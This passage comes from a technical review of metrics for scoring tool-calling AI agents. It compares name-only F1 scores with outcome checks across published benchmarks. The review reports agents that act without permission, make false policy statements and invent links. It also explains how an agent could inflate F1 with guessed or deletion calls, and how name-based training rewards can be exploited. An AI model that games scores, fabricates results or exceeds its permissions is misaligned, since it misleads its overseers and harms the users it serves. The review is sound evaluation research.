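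*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) measured how success falls as chains of function calls get longer. The agent had to work out which artificial functions, all with meaningless names, to call to reach a target value. A function returned the correct number only if it got exactly the right inputs. Otherwise it returned a random wrong number and no error, so a broken chain looked much like a working one.

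GPT-5, now an old model, succeeded on 72.5% of tasks that needed 5 functions, 38.2% of those that needed 10 and 15.0% of those that needed 20. If errors were independent and equally likely at every call, the 5-function result would imply 53% success at 10 functions, so the 10-function tasks were harder than this assumption predicts. The assumption fits well from 10 functions to 20, where it predicts 14.6% (0.382 squared). The failures include wrong functions as well as wrong arguments.

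In another test, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3% when software restated the values from earlier calls at every step. Many of its failures therefore probably came from losing track of values it had already obtained.

Counting calls would have been enough to detect some models' failures but not others'. On the tasks that needed 20 functions, GPT-5 made an average of 22.0 calls when it succeeded and 23.7 when it failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 20.0 when it succeeded and 1.3 when it failed, so it must usually have stopped almost at once. A name-only score would give those failed runs a very low recall.

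### NESTFUL: five scores for the same calls

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for calls that use the results of earlier calls. Of its 1,861 tasks, 1,415 are mathematical word problems that need an average of 5.1 calls. The other 446 use general Python functions and need an average of 2.1 calls.

In the main test, the model writes the whole list of calls before any of them runs, so it has no results to copy. It labels each call and refers to the result by that label, as in `$var_1.result$`. The software fills in the value when it runs the calls.

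One problem asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet wide. The reference calls square_area on 3.4, divides the result by 2, divides that by pi, and takes the square root, which gives 1.36 feet. Here are two other ways to use the same four function names:

| Run | Function-name F1 | Share of reference calls matched, with arguments | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last call takes the square root of the second result, skipping the division by pi | 1 | 0.75 | 2.40 feet (wrong) |
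| The agent divides by pi first and then by 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.36 feet (right) |

The wrong run matches more of the reference than the correct run does, even though it has a broken link between calls and its circle wouldn't fit on the poster. Only checking the answer ranks the correct run higher.

Basu and colleagues report five scores for each model. Function F1 and parameter F1 compare the names of functions and arguments. Partial match is the share of calls that match the reference in both name and argument values, and full match requires the whole sequence to match. Win rate is the share of tasks on which the calls run and produce the correct answer. These are some of their results when the prompt contained three worked examples:

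| Model | Function F1 | Parameter F1 | Partial match | Full match | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Hammer2.0-7B | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| xLAM-8x22B | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

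GPT-4o's win rate is more than twice its full-match score. Basu and colleagues explain that models often reach the right answer by a different route, as in the run that divides by pi first. Such a run fails full match but still counts as a win.

Llama-3.1-8B and xLAM-8x22B have more full matches than wins, which is harder to explain. Basu and colleagues ran every reference sequence and kept only those that produced the recorded answer, so a sequence that matches completely should also win. Perhaps the matching ignored some detail, such as a label, that the software needed to run the calls. The parameter F1 scores are also surprisingly low if they cover only argument names, since a call with the wrong argument names would normally fail.

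The best models won about 75% of the time when a task had a single link, and much less often when it had two or more. Tasks in which one call needed the results of two others were particularly hard.

Part of the difficulty was the label notation, which the open models had probably never seen in training. Basu and colleagues also let some models work step by step, seeing each result before making the next call, so they didn't need labels. Mixtral-8x22B's win rate was 0.30 this way, compared with 0.07 when it wrote all the calls at once after one worked example. DeepSeek-V3 improved only from 0.43 to 0.46, and Hammer2.0-7B got worse. NESTFUL's main scores therefore measure a harder and somewhat different skill than the one used by an agent like CodeNav, which sees results as it goes.

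Newer models show the same gap between names and answers. In the table below, the GPT-5.4 scores come from *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) and the other two rows from Popescu and colleagues:

| Model | Function F1 | Parameter F1 | Partial match | Full match | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.774 | 0.329 | 0.246 | 0.345 |
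| Ouro-2.6B | 0.922 | 0.680 | 0.295 | 0.204 | 0.371 |

Qwen3-8B had an almost perfect F1 for function names but got the right answer on only about a third of tasks, so most of its failures must have come from something other than its choice of functions. It is unlikely to be better than GPT-5.4 at choosing functions, so the two models' tests probably had different set-ups, and their F1 scores shouldn't be compared.

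Ouro-2.6B is a looped language model, which runs the same layers several times before it produces each piece of text. It scored much lower than Qwen3-8B on all four matching scores but 2.6 points higher on win rate. With 1,861 tasks, the win rate difference could be chance, but Qwen3-8B's higher matching scores clearly didn't come with more correct answers.

### Scoring the links and the sources of arguments

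A developer can see from the win rate that a chain failed, but not where. ToolLIFT (You et al.) scores the links themselves, using link F1. The plan labels each argument's value as coming either directly from the user's request or from a specific earlier call. In the alarm run with the old token, the agent uses the new token in two of the three calls that need it. If each call counts separately, link recall is 2/3 and precision is 1, so link F1 is 0.80.

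On Seal-Tools, which includes nested calls, You and colleagues compared several planning methods, all using Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Tool-name F1 | Link F1 | Plans with correct calls and arguments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolNet | 92.61 | 3.42 | 0.54 |
| GTool | 92.49 | 54.83 | 43.37 |
| ToolRL | 96.38 | 61.56 | 53.41 |
| ToolLIFT | 98.68 | 64.80 | 56.63 |

ToolNet and GTool have nearly the same F1 for tool names, but GTool produced about 80 times as many correct plans. Their link scores differ clearly. You et al. ran these comparisons themselves, and ToolNet may have done so badly partly because it wasn't designed to state where arguments come from.

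You and colleagues also report a source error rate, the percentage of arguments for which the model chose the wrong source. In ToolLIFT's training, the model gets no credit for an argument value if it confuses a direct value with an earlier result. A reference to an earlier result must point to exactly the right call, while a direct value can earn partial credit for similar wording. When they replaced this reward with plain exact matching, the source error rate on a set of everyday tasks was 10.15%, compared with 5.54% for the full method, and 58.0% of plans were correct, compared with 69.3%. Tool-name F1 differed by only 0.4 points, so a developer who looked only at names would have missed almost all of the effect.

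When scoring sources, You et al. assume that each argument has only one, which is false for an email that combines a share price with an exchange rate. The plans they score state their sources explicitly, but an ordinary log contains only values, so a grader would have to infer each source by looking for the same value in earlier results. This works well for an 18-character token but badly for the number 2, which may appear in several unrelated results.

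### Checking results against a calculator

A grader can check a calculator's results by redoing the calculations. In ARCHER, Dixit and colleagues re-evaluate the expression in each calculator call and compare the answer with the recorded result. Observation consistency, the share of calls for which the two agree, was 0.84 after the first stage of training and 0.93 after the second. After the second stage, tool precision was 0.83 and tool recall was 0.79.

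The consistency check is a weak test for invented results in ARCHER, because the software inserts the results and the model has little opportunity to invent them. A call that can't run gets no credit for consistency, and such calls may explain much of the gap between 0.93 and 1. The check would be more informative for an agent that reports its own results, because a grader could compare the report with the log.

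Consistency also doesn't show that the agent calculated the right thing or used the answer properly. If a problem needs 48/6 and the agent asks for 48×6, the recorded result of 288 is perfectly consistent. Dixit and colleagues therefore also looked at where each solution first went wrong:

| Where the first error occurred | After the first stage of training (% of problems) | After the second stage (% of problems) |
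|---|---|---|
| Understanding or planning | 8.64 | 4.84 |
| Making the calculator call or handling its result | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| After a correct calculator result | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| No error | 79.06 | 85.96 |

The second stage reduced errors before and during calculator use much more than errors after it. By the end, about a third of the remaining failures began after the calculator had returned a correct result. Neither a name-only score nor the consistency check can detect those failures.

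### The right ticket priority without the counts

An agent can also get the right result when one call fails to supply the information the next one needs. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that had to count the characters in two text files and set a support ticket's priority according to the counts. The agent found the files but ran the counting command, wc, on the name of their directory. It never got the counts, but it set the priority to 2, which was correct because the files had 20 and 18 characters and neither count was above the threshold of 20.

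The benchmark failed the run because the counting step was wrong, while a check of the ticket alone would have passed it. With name-only scoring, the result depends on how repeated calls are counted. If the reference counts each file in a separate call, multiset matching detects one missing wc call, but set matching detects no error.

Failing the run seems right if the score is meant to predict how the agent will do on other tickets. With one more character in the longer file, the same behaviour would have produced the wrong priority. A benchmark could expose this kind of luck without inspecting the calls, by repeating the task with files of different lengths and checking whether the priority changes when it should.

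## Does a higher score mean that more tasks are done?

A name-only score misses many errors, but it could still be a useful guide if agents with higher scores also finished more tasks. Someone who relies on the score in this way may be assuming any of three things:

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Matching the reference names is necessary for success | Runs that succeed with different names |
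| Matching the reference names is sufficient for success | Runs that match the names and fail |
| The score ranks agents correctly | Two agents that a name-only score and an outcome score put in opposite orders |

A higher score can mean that more tasks are done even if calling the right functions isn't enough to finish a task. Suppose two agents both fail 30% of the runs in which they call the right functions, and all the runs in which they don't. The agent that calls the right functions more often still finishes more tasks.

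The best way to test the first two claims is to check, for every run, whether the function names matched and whether the task succeeded. Benchmarks usually publish only averages, but these are sometimes enough to prove a claim false.

### Necessary and sufficient

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, collected 5,670 requests that need tools for travel, finance, music and other everyday purposes. Requests whose calls are independent come in a simple version, which states what the user needs, and a hard version, which only implies it. In chained requests, one call needs the result of another. A language-model judge compares the final answer with a reference answer. These are some of the results, in percent, for models that are now old:

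| Model | Requests | Names match exactly | Average name recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | Simple | 84.6 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | Hard | 44.5 | 66.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | Hard | 15.5 | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Chained | 82.4 | 83.7 | 79.1 |

The share of runs that include every reference function can't be higher than the average recall, so Claude 4 called all the reference functions in at most 85.5% of the simple tasks. Yet the judge marked 90.5% of its answers correct. If the judge is reliable, Claude 4 reached the right answer in at least 5% of the tasks without calling every reference function, so an agent doesn't need to match all the names to complete a task.

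On the hard requests, at least 59% of GPT-5 mini's correct answers came from runs whose function names didn't exactly match the reference. Some of those runs may still have called every reference function, because extra calls also prevent an exact match.

Qwen3-235B's results on chained requests count against the second claim. It had more exact matches than correct answers, so on at least 3.3% of the tasks it named the right functions but gave a wrong answer. The true share could be much higher, because correct answers in runs without an exact match narrow the gap between the two totals. The NESTFUL results are stronger evidence, since Qwen3-8B had an almost perfect function F1 but solved only about a third of the tasks.

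### From finding a tool to answering the user

*TRAJECT-Bench* gives the model its tools at the start. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) uses the benchmark's hard requests in a different set-up, in which the agent first has to search for tools in a pool of hundreds. GPT-5.5 had these results over 720 runs:

| Stage | What the score measures | Score (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
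| Discovery | Reference functions that the agent's searches returned | 75.2 | 24.8 |
| Selection | Reference functions that it called | 68.0 | 7.2 |
| Use | Reference calls that it made with the right arguments | 66.0 | 2.0 |
| Answer | Tasks with a fully correct answer | 68.1 | not comparable |

The last row has no loss because it is a share of tasks, while the others are shares of functions or calls.

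The selection score is a form of name-only recall, and it accounts for 32 of the 34 points lost by the end of the third stage. This understates how much arguments matter, because the set-up gave the agent chances to correct its mistakes. The simulated tools returned a result only if the agent chose a reference function and gave it the right arguments. Otherwise they returned a message to reconsider the choice of tool or arguments, and the agent could keep trying. Only 50.5% of its relevant calls matched a reference call. With real tools, many of the calls with wrong arguments would have run without an error, giving the agent no reason to correct them.

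The researchers also gave the agent notes from its earlier tasks. With notes on both successes and failures, selection recall rose from 68.0% to 74.5% and correct answers rose from 68.1% to 73.2%, so for this agent, higher selection recall went with more finished tasks. However, notes on failures alone led to higher selection recall than notes on successes alone (73.9% against 72.2%) but slightly fewer correct answers (71.0% against 72.2%), although the difference in answers could be due to chance.

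### ToolTalk's stricter rule

*ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) tests assistants on 28 easy conversations, each with one reference call, and 50 hard ones, each with at least three. A conversation succeeds only if the assistant matches every reference call and takes no incorrect action. An action is a call that changes something, such as sending an email. It is incorrect if it runs without an error but matches no reference call. Unnecessary look-ups don't prevent success because they change nothing and so don't count as actions.

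The F1 scores below are the harmonic means of the published precision and recall. All figures are percentages:

| Conversations | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | GPT-3.5 | 42.4 | 89.3 | 57.5 | 85.7 |
| Easy | GPT-4 | 69.2 | 96.4 | 80.6 | 92.8 |
| Hard | GPT-3.5 | 54.6 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 26.0 |
| Hard | GPT-4 | 74.9 | 79.0 | 76.9 | 50.0 |

In each set, GPT-4 has a higher F1 and a higher success rate than GPT-3.5, as the ranking claim predicts. But GPT-3.5 has a higher F1 on the hard conversations than on the easy ones, even though its success rate on the hard ones is less than a third as high. When there is only one reference call, a single extra look-up halves the precision, even if it is harmless.

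On the hard conversations, GPT-4's recall is 29 points higher than its success rate. Farn and Shin compare the arguments of actions and the results of look-ups as well as function names. Ignoring arguments and results can only add matches, so recall based on names alone would be at least as high, and the gap at least as wide. Part of the gap comes from errors accumulating over several calls, since an agent with a 79% chance of getting each call right has only a 49% chance of getting three right if errors are independent.

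Farn and Shin also classified the turns in which the models failed. In 26% of GPT-4's failing turns, it chose the right tool but gave wrong arguments or left some out, which would not lower a name-only score. In 42%, it left out a tool or chose the wrong one, which comparing tool names would reveal. In the rest, it made a call before the user had supplied the necessary information, usually with invented values.

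On the hard conversations, GPT-4's F1 was almost 16 points higher than GPT-3.5's, but a slightly larger share of its actions were incorrect (25.1%, compared with 23.9%).

ToolTalk's success rule is based on the reference calls, so a run that completes the task in another valid way counts as a failure. ToolTalk therefore can't be used to test whether an agent must match the reference to complete the task.

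### How closely the scores track numeric answers

In *TerraBench*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated how strongly several tool-use scores correlate with the quality of the final answer. Their 403 tasks combine sources such as satellite images, weather records and simulations, and many of the reference solutions have 50 to 60 steps. Most answers are numbers. A number within the accepted tolerance scores 1, and the score halves for each further tolerance width of error.

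| Tool-use score | What it compares | Correlation with the numeric score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool accuracy | Share of reference steps matched by the same tool or one from the same group | 0.36 |
| Order | Overlap and order of the tool groups | 0.36 |
| Tool-category F1 | Tool groups, counting repeats | 0.33 |
| Argument accuracy | Argument names and values in the matched steps | 0.19 |

Tool-category F1 is the closest to CodeNav's score, though it is coarser because it compares groups such as "satellite imagery" rather than individual tools. With a correlation of 0.33, a straight-line prediction from this F1 would account for about 11% of the variation in the numeric score.

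The correlation of 0.36 between tool accuracy and the numeric score probably treats each model's attempt at each task as one observation. Nguyen and colleagues don't state this beside the correlations, but they use that unit in a related analysis. Their published averages support the same reading, because counting each model as a single observation gives a much higher correlation of about 0.86. Tool accuracy is thus a weak guide to whether a particular run produced the right numbers, but on this benchmark it separates strong models from weak ones quite well.

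The related analysis used the tool-use scores together to predict whether a run got every number within tolerance. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed run, the prediction favoured the successful run about 80% of the time. That is much better than the 50% expected by chance, but it would still be a poor substitute for checking the answer.

Argument accuracy has the lowest correlation, which might suggest that arguments matter least. There are several other explanations:

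- The score covers only matched steps. GPT-5.4 had the highest argument accuracy of any model, 54%, but it matched only 24% of the reference steps and had a numeric score of 12.
- It varies less between the better models. The six frontier models range from 40% to 54% on argument accuracy and from 18% to 54% on tool accuracy. A narrow range tends to lower a correlation.
- The matching may be noisy. A search area with slightly different boundaries could give almost the same result and still count as a wrong value.
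- It is an average. A run with 49 correct arguments and one wrong year scores 98%, but the wrong year may ruin the answer.

The error analysis also suggests that arguments are important. Wrong argument values appeared in 70% to 97% of failed tasks, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a wrong tool in only 27.5% of its failed tasks. An error that occurs in nearly every failed run, and perhaps in many successful ones, may cause many failures without correlating strongly with the result.

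### When the rankings disagree

Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *T1-Bench*, report a name-only F1 that counts repeated calls, like CodeNav's. They tested 12 models on customer-service conversations about flights, hotels, restaurants and similar services, three times each. A run passes if it includes every reference call, with all the reference arguments and identical outputs. This isn't a check of the final state, but it covers the arguments and results that F1 leaves out. Here are seven of the models, with figures in percent:

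| Model | Name-only F1 | Passed at least one of three runs | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 50.7 | 34.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.6 | 61.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.4 | 50.7 | 34.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 90.2 | 56.0 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 37.0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 73.7 | 20.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.5 | 36.6 | 8.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the best F1 of the 12 models, but it is tied for seventh on passing at least once and comes fourth on passing all three times. Across the models, the rank correlation with F1 is about 0.60 for passing at least once and 0.86 for passing all three times, so how much F1 and task success disagree depends heavily on the definition of success.

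The four models with the lowest F1 are also the bottom four on both pass rates. The other eight are within 3.4 F1 points of each other, and their order by F1 is a poor guide to their order by pass rate. One reason is that extra calls lower F1 but don't prevent a pass.

*TRAJECT-Bench* shows a clearer conflict between name scores and correct answers, in two versions of one agent. In the first version, Claude 4 answered the hard requests directly, with the relevant tools described in its input. In the second, it worked in steps and got a new selection of tools before each step. Name recall rose from 66.8% to 70.3% and exact matches from 44.5% to 47.2%, but correct answers fell from 51.7% to 43.8%. He et al. conclude that working in steps consistently improves tool use. That is true of the name scores here, but a developer who wants correct answers should probably choose the first version. On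 m&m's, feedback had the opposite effect for some models, lowering tool F1 while improving the final outputs.

Sometimes the outcome score is the misleading one. On *TerraBench*, Qwen3.5-9B had about twice the tool-category F1 of Qwen3-VL-8B (23.6 against 12.2) but a much lower numeric score (1.3 against 5.1). In 97% of Qwen3.5-9B's failed tasks, the answer's format was wrong or missing, and the software gives no credit for a number it can't read. The two models' numeric scores may reflect formatting more than how well they use tools.

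### How outcome scores work

To score the final state, a benchmark needs a fixed starting state, a correct end state and a program that compares the correct end state with the agent's. In τ-bench, these states are database contents. BFCL also checks the final state in the multi-turn tasks added in its third version. Other recent BFCL results, such as those of Patel and colleagues, still come from comparing calls.

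*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Toolathlon, a benchmark with 108 tasks in applications such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. In one task, the agent has to collect students' programs from an inbox, run them, and enter a grade of 10 or 0 on the course website. A script can check those grades without looking at which functions the agent called. For facts that change, such as train times, the script looks up the current answer when it scores the run.

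This takes a lot of work. Each task took a graduate student four to six hours to implement, and each round of checking took about five hours more. The scripts are also specific to their tasks, whereas the formula for a name-only score works for any list of functions.

In late 2025, the best model on Toolathlon, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. The leading models rarely called functions that didn't exist, so they must usually have failed for other reasons. Newer models can do much better on other outcome tests. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs.

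### What outcome scores hide

An agent can reach the right outcome while breaking the rules. In *BABA-Bench*, agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those. They lacked a necessary permission in 164 runs, acted or sent a message without evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88, and some runs had more than one violation. The share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest.

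Counting violations can also change the ranking. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, but 36% of its successful runs broke a rule, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on outcomes but tied for seventh when only runs without violations counted.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found the same problem on τ-bench. They had GPT-5 check whether agents followed the company's policy, described it and the customer's data accurately, did what they said they had done, and respected the customer's wishes and questions. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, before and after removing those with a violation:

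| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, no violations | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi only if violations are ignored. GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of the other models, which is a reason for caution. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as violations and agreed with about 94% to 95% of those judgments, but this doesn't show how many violations it missed.

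The seriousness of a violation matters too. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-bench, and found a procedural violation in 48 of them. But in 449 of the 723 violations across all the Claude runs, the model wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibited but few customers would mind.

A name-only score can detect some violations that an outcome score misses. Precision falls if the agent calls a prohibited function, and recall falls if it skips a required identity check. Neither score would detect a false statement about a refund policy, because the agent makes it in a message, not a function call. False statements about policies or data made up 55% of Mistral's violations on the airline tasks.

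An agent can also get a good outcome score by luck, as with the ticket priority and the do-nothing agent. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench's simulated customers also caused accidental successes. A customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out.

Answers from memory are a related problem when the benchmark checks only the answer. In one run in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, the user asked for a fact about the number 42, an example of the word "excellent" in use and links to learning resources. The agent's only search found a dictionary but no tools for the other two requests. It answered from memory and made up plausible links. A check of only the fact about 42 could pass, since a model may well know one, but answering from memory also produced the false links.

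Finally, an outcome score doesn't show where an agent went wrong. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, Kimi left out an average of 0.70 reference actions per run and Mistral only 0.28, yet Kimi succeeded more often (48% against 40%). Judged by success rates alone, the two agents would seem roughly similar in ability. The missing actions suggest that a developer should look for skipped steps in Kimi's runs, and for wrong or unnecessary actions in Mistral's.

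## When does a correct agent lose points, and what raises the score without better work?

Most tasks can be solved correctly in several ways, but a name-only score usually compares the agent's calls with just one of them, so an agent can lose points for correct work. It can also gain points by calling functions it has little reason to call.

### What a valid alternative costs

In each of these runs of the alarm task, the user gets both alarms and the meeting is cancelled. CancelEvent is an invented function that does the same job as DeleteMeeting.

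| Run | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent tool: the agent cancels the meeting with CancelEvent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shorter route: the conversation already contains a valid token, so the agent skips GetUserToken | 1 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| Harmless check: the agent calls QueryMeeting before it deletes the meeting | 0.8 | 1 | 0.889 |
| Retry: the first AddAlarm call fails and the agent repeats it | 0.8 | 1 | 0.889 |

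The last row assumes that the grader counts failed calls, as CodeNav's definition does.

Some faulty runs score at least as well. An agent that forgets one of the alarms also gets an F1 of 0.857, and one that sets both for the wrong time gets 1.

These losses matter most when two agents have different habits. If one agent adds a harmless check on a third of its four-call tasks, its average F1 falls by 3.7 points, which is more than the 3.2-point gap between CodeNav's two conditions on API-Bank.

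### Accepting more than one route

Ma and colleagues generated alternative plans for m&m's. For each tool, they looked for substitutes with the same input and output types, and asked GPT-4 to suggest others with the same purpose. They checked the substitutes by hand, then combined the valid ones across all positions in the plan. For example, a plan that classifies an image and then generates text has three alternatives, which replace the classifier with image captioning, visual question answering or object detection.

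Accepting these alternatives raised the share of plans with all the right tools in order by 0 to 4.65 points, depending on the model and the set-up. When models wrote the whole plan at once and got feedback only on its format, GPT-4 rose from 70.6% to 72.4% and Mixtral from 45.8% to 49.9%. The ranking of the six models in this comparison didn't change. About 6% of the GPT-4 plans that had failed against the single reference matched an alternative.

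The effect could be larger on other benchmarks. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write each request to fit a chain of tools, so the recorded chain is often the most natural answer. Their method also finds only substitutes for recorded tools, so a plan that skips an unnecessary step still fails. They checked the substitutes for each tool, not for each request, so some may be wrong in context. For example, the caption "a dog on a sofa" is enough for writing a story but not for finding facts about the breed.

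A grader can also record several complete solutions and score the run against the best match, as CodeNav's did for some m&m's queries. AuditKIT picks the accepted solution that gives the highest F1, breaking ties by recall and then order, and computes all its reference-based scores from that solution. Arora and colleagues call this "an optimistic measure" because the software picks the solution after seeing what the agent did.

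Scoring an agent against its best-matching route can give a failed run a high score. Suppose an agent must email someone a share price, and the accepted routes are QueryStock and SendEmail, or SearchEngine, Wiki and SendEmail. The agent calls SearchEngine, finds nothing useful, and emails a guess. Its F1 is 0.5 against the first route and 0.8 against the second, so it gets the higher score, 0.8. Adding a route to the list can raise a failed run's score but never lower it, so tasks with more listed routes are easier to score well on. An agent that takes a valid but unlisted route still loses points.

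Grouping equivalent tools takes less work than listing complete routes. In TerraBench, an agent can match a reference step with any tool from the same group. This is fair only if the tools are interchangeable for the task. Two sources of satellite images, for example, may cover different regions or dates.

A model can also judge whether a tool suits the request. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) treats the benchmark's reference tool as one of several that may be satisfactory, and its judge combines fixed rules with a language model's verdict. This suits open registries, where anyone can publish a near-copy of an existing tool. In one test, near-copies pushed the reference tool off the agent's shortlist in 89% of trials within ten rounds. An agent that never sees the reference tool can't match its name, even if it picks a suitable copy.

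In that test the copies had descriptions but no working code, so choosing one was a real mistake. A judge that reads only descriptions could make the same mistake. Yeon and colleagues also study the choice of a single tool. Judging a whole sequence of calls is harder, because a tool that suits the request may still be useless at that point in the run. If a benchmark has the resources to score outcomes, it can do so without a list of routes.

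### Calling every function on the list

Suppose an agent calls every available function once, without reading the request. If there are N functions and the task needs n of them, once each, recall is 1 and precision is n/N. F1 is then 2n/(N + n):

| Functions listed | Functions needed | F1 for calling everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33 (as in m&m's) | 3 | 0.17 |
| 73 (as in API-Bank) | 2 | 0.05 |

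An F1 of 0.75 is good when an agent has 73 functions to choose from but unimpressive when it has five, so scores from function lists of different lengths can't be compared without a baseline.

An agent that picks functions at random also does best by calling all of them. If it calls k different functions, its expected F1 is 2kn/(N(k + n)), which rises with k until the agent has called all N. But an agent can beat this baseline without reading the request if some functions are needed much more often than others. On the alarm task, calling only GetUserToken gives an F1 of 0.40, while calling all 73 API-Bank functions once gives 0.08. A benchmark should therefore also report the score for always calling its most common functions.

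A simple correction is to subtract the baseline from the score and divide the result by one minus the baseline. Calling every listed function then scores 0 and a perfect run scores 1, however long the list is. An F1 of 0.80 becomes 0.20 when five functions are listed and three are needed, and an F1 of 0.60 becomes 0.58 when 73 are listed and two are needed.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a different correction, called Bits-over-Random. They apply it to a step before the agent calls any tools, when software chooses which tools to show it. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the observed success rate to the success rate of a random selection of the same size. A selection succeeds if it includes at least one relevant tool.

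In one paper's example, four of 58 tools are relevant. A perfect selector scores about 1.7 bits if it shows five tools and 0.28 bits if it shows 20. It scores 0 if it shows all 58, because a random selection of 58 tools would also include the relevant ones.

This rule is too lenient for scoring calls. In the alarm task, calling GetUserToken alone would count as a success. Repantis and colleagues also describe a version for recall, which divides the observed recall by the recall expected from a random selection. Under this version, an agent that calls every function would score 0 bits. But a perfect agent would score 0.7 bits when the task needs three of five functions and 5.2 bits when it needs two of 73, so these scores aren't comparable between lists either, unless the grader divides them by the maximum.

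In a related paper, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Repantis, Gawde and colleagues trained a small program to decide how many tools to show for each request. They rewarded one version using Bits-over-Random and another using F1. When only one tool is right and it is among the K shown, F1 is 2/(K + 1), regardless of how many tools exist. Showing a second tool therefore cuts the F1 reward by a third, but with 50 candidates it cuts the Bits-over-Random reward by only 18%.

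Despite this, the program trained on F1 did not consistently show fewer tools than the other version. On ToolBench, a large collection of web services, it showed 1.5 tools on average and included the right one for 47.6% of requests, while the other version showed 4.4 and included the right one for 61.9%. On another benchmark, MetaTool, the program trained on F1 showed more tools (3.0 against 2.3) but included the right one less often (69.0% against 73.3%). On BFCL, with a better ranking of the candidates, the two versions did about equally well.

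### When an extra guess pays

An agent can raise its expected F1 by guessing, even without calling every function. Suppose it has M matches, and its calls and the reference calls total S, so its F1 is 2M/S. If it makes one more call that has probability p of matching, its expected F1 becomes 2(M + p)/(S + 1). This is higher than 2M/S whenever p is greater than M/S, which is half the current F1.

An agent with an F1 of 0.6 therefore gains on average from any call that has more than a 30% chance of being in the reference. This holds whether the call looks up a meeting or deletes it. An agent can thus raise its expected score by deleting something when the deletion is probably wrong, which a user would rarely want.

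### Name matching as a training reward

This is a bigger problem when the score is used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, software gives each attempt a reward, and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely.

If the reward depends only on function names, setting an alarm for 18:30 earns as much as setting it for the correct time, 6:30, so the reward doesn't train the model to choose the right time. An F1 reward also discourages harmless checks and encourages guessed calls whose chance of matching is above the break-even point.

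A direct test would be to train one model on function names alone and an otherwise identical model on function names and arguments. A search of studies from 2025 and 2026 found no such comparison, but some of the studies provide indirect evidence.

The closest work is *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to choose between single tools and "skills" that run several tools in sequence. The main part of the reward depends on how many of the reference tools the agent used and in what order, and ignores arguments. A name that contains the reference name earns partial credit, so a call to undelete_file could earn some credit where the reference has delete_file.

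The researchers added several safeguards to keep the agent from exploiting the reward. A skill earns credit only if it contains reference tools, and repeated calls to the same skill incur a penalty. A cap on the total skill bonus is meant to stop the agent from calling skills just for the reward. A bonus for short runs applies only when the agent has made enough progress on the task.

Averaged over three benchmarks and two models, the full method had a tool F1 of 48.2 and a success rate of 36.5%, as judged by a language model that also counted partial successes. A model trained only to imitate successful runs scored 36.1 and 22.9%. So a reward based largely on function names can coincide with better results. But the experiment doesn't show what agents would learn from names alone, because the reward for skills also depended on whether their internal steps ran successfully, and the agents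 had already learned from complete calls, with arguments, before this training began.

A higher F1 didn't always come with a higher success rate. For Llama-3.1-8B on TRAJECT-Bench, giving the agent skills without the rest of the method raised F1 from 43.4 to 46.4 but lowered success from 33.9% to 30.7%. With 100 tasks, the drop in success could be due to chance.

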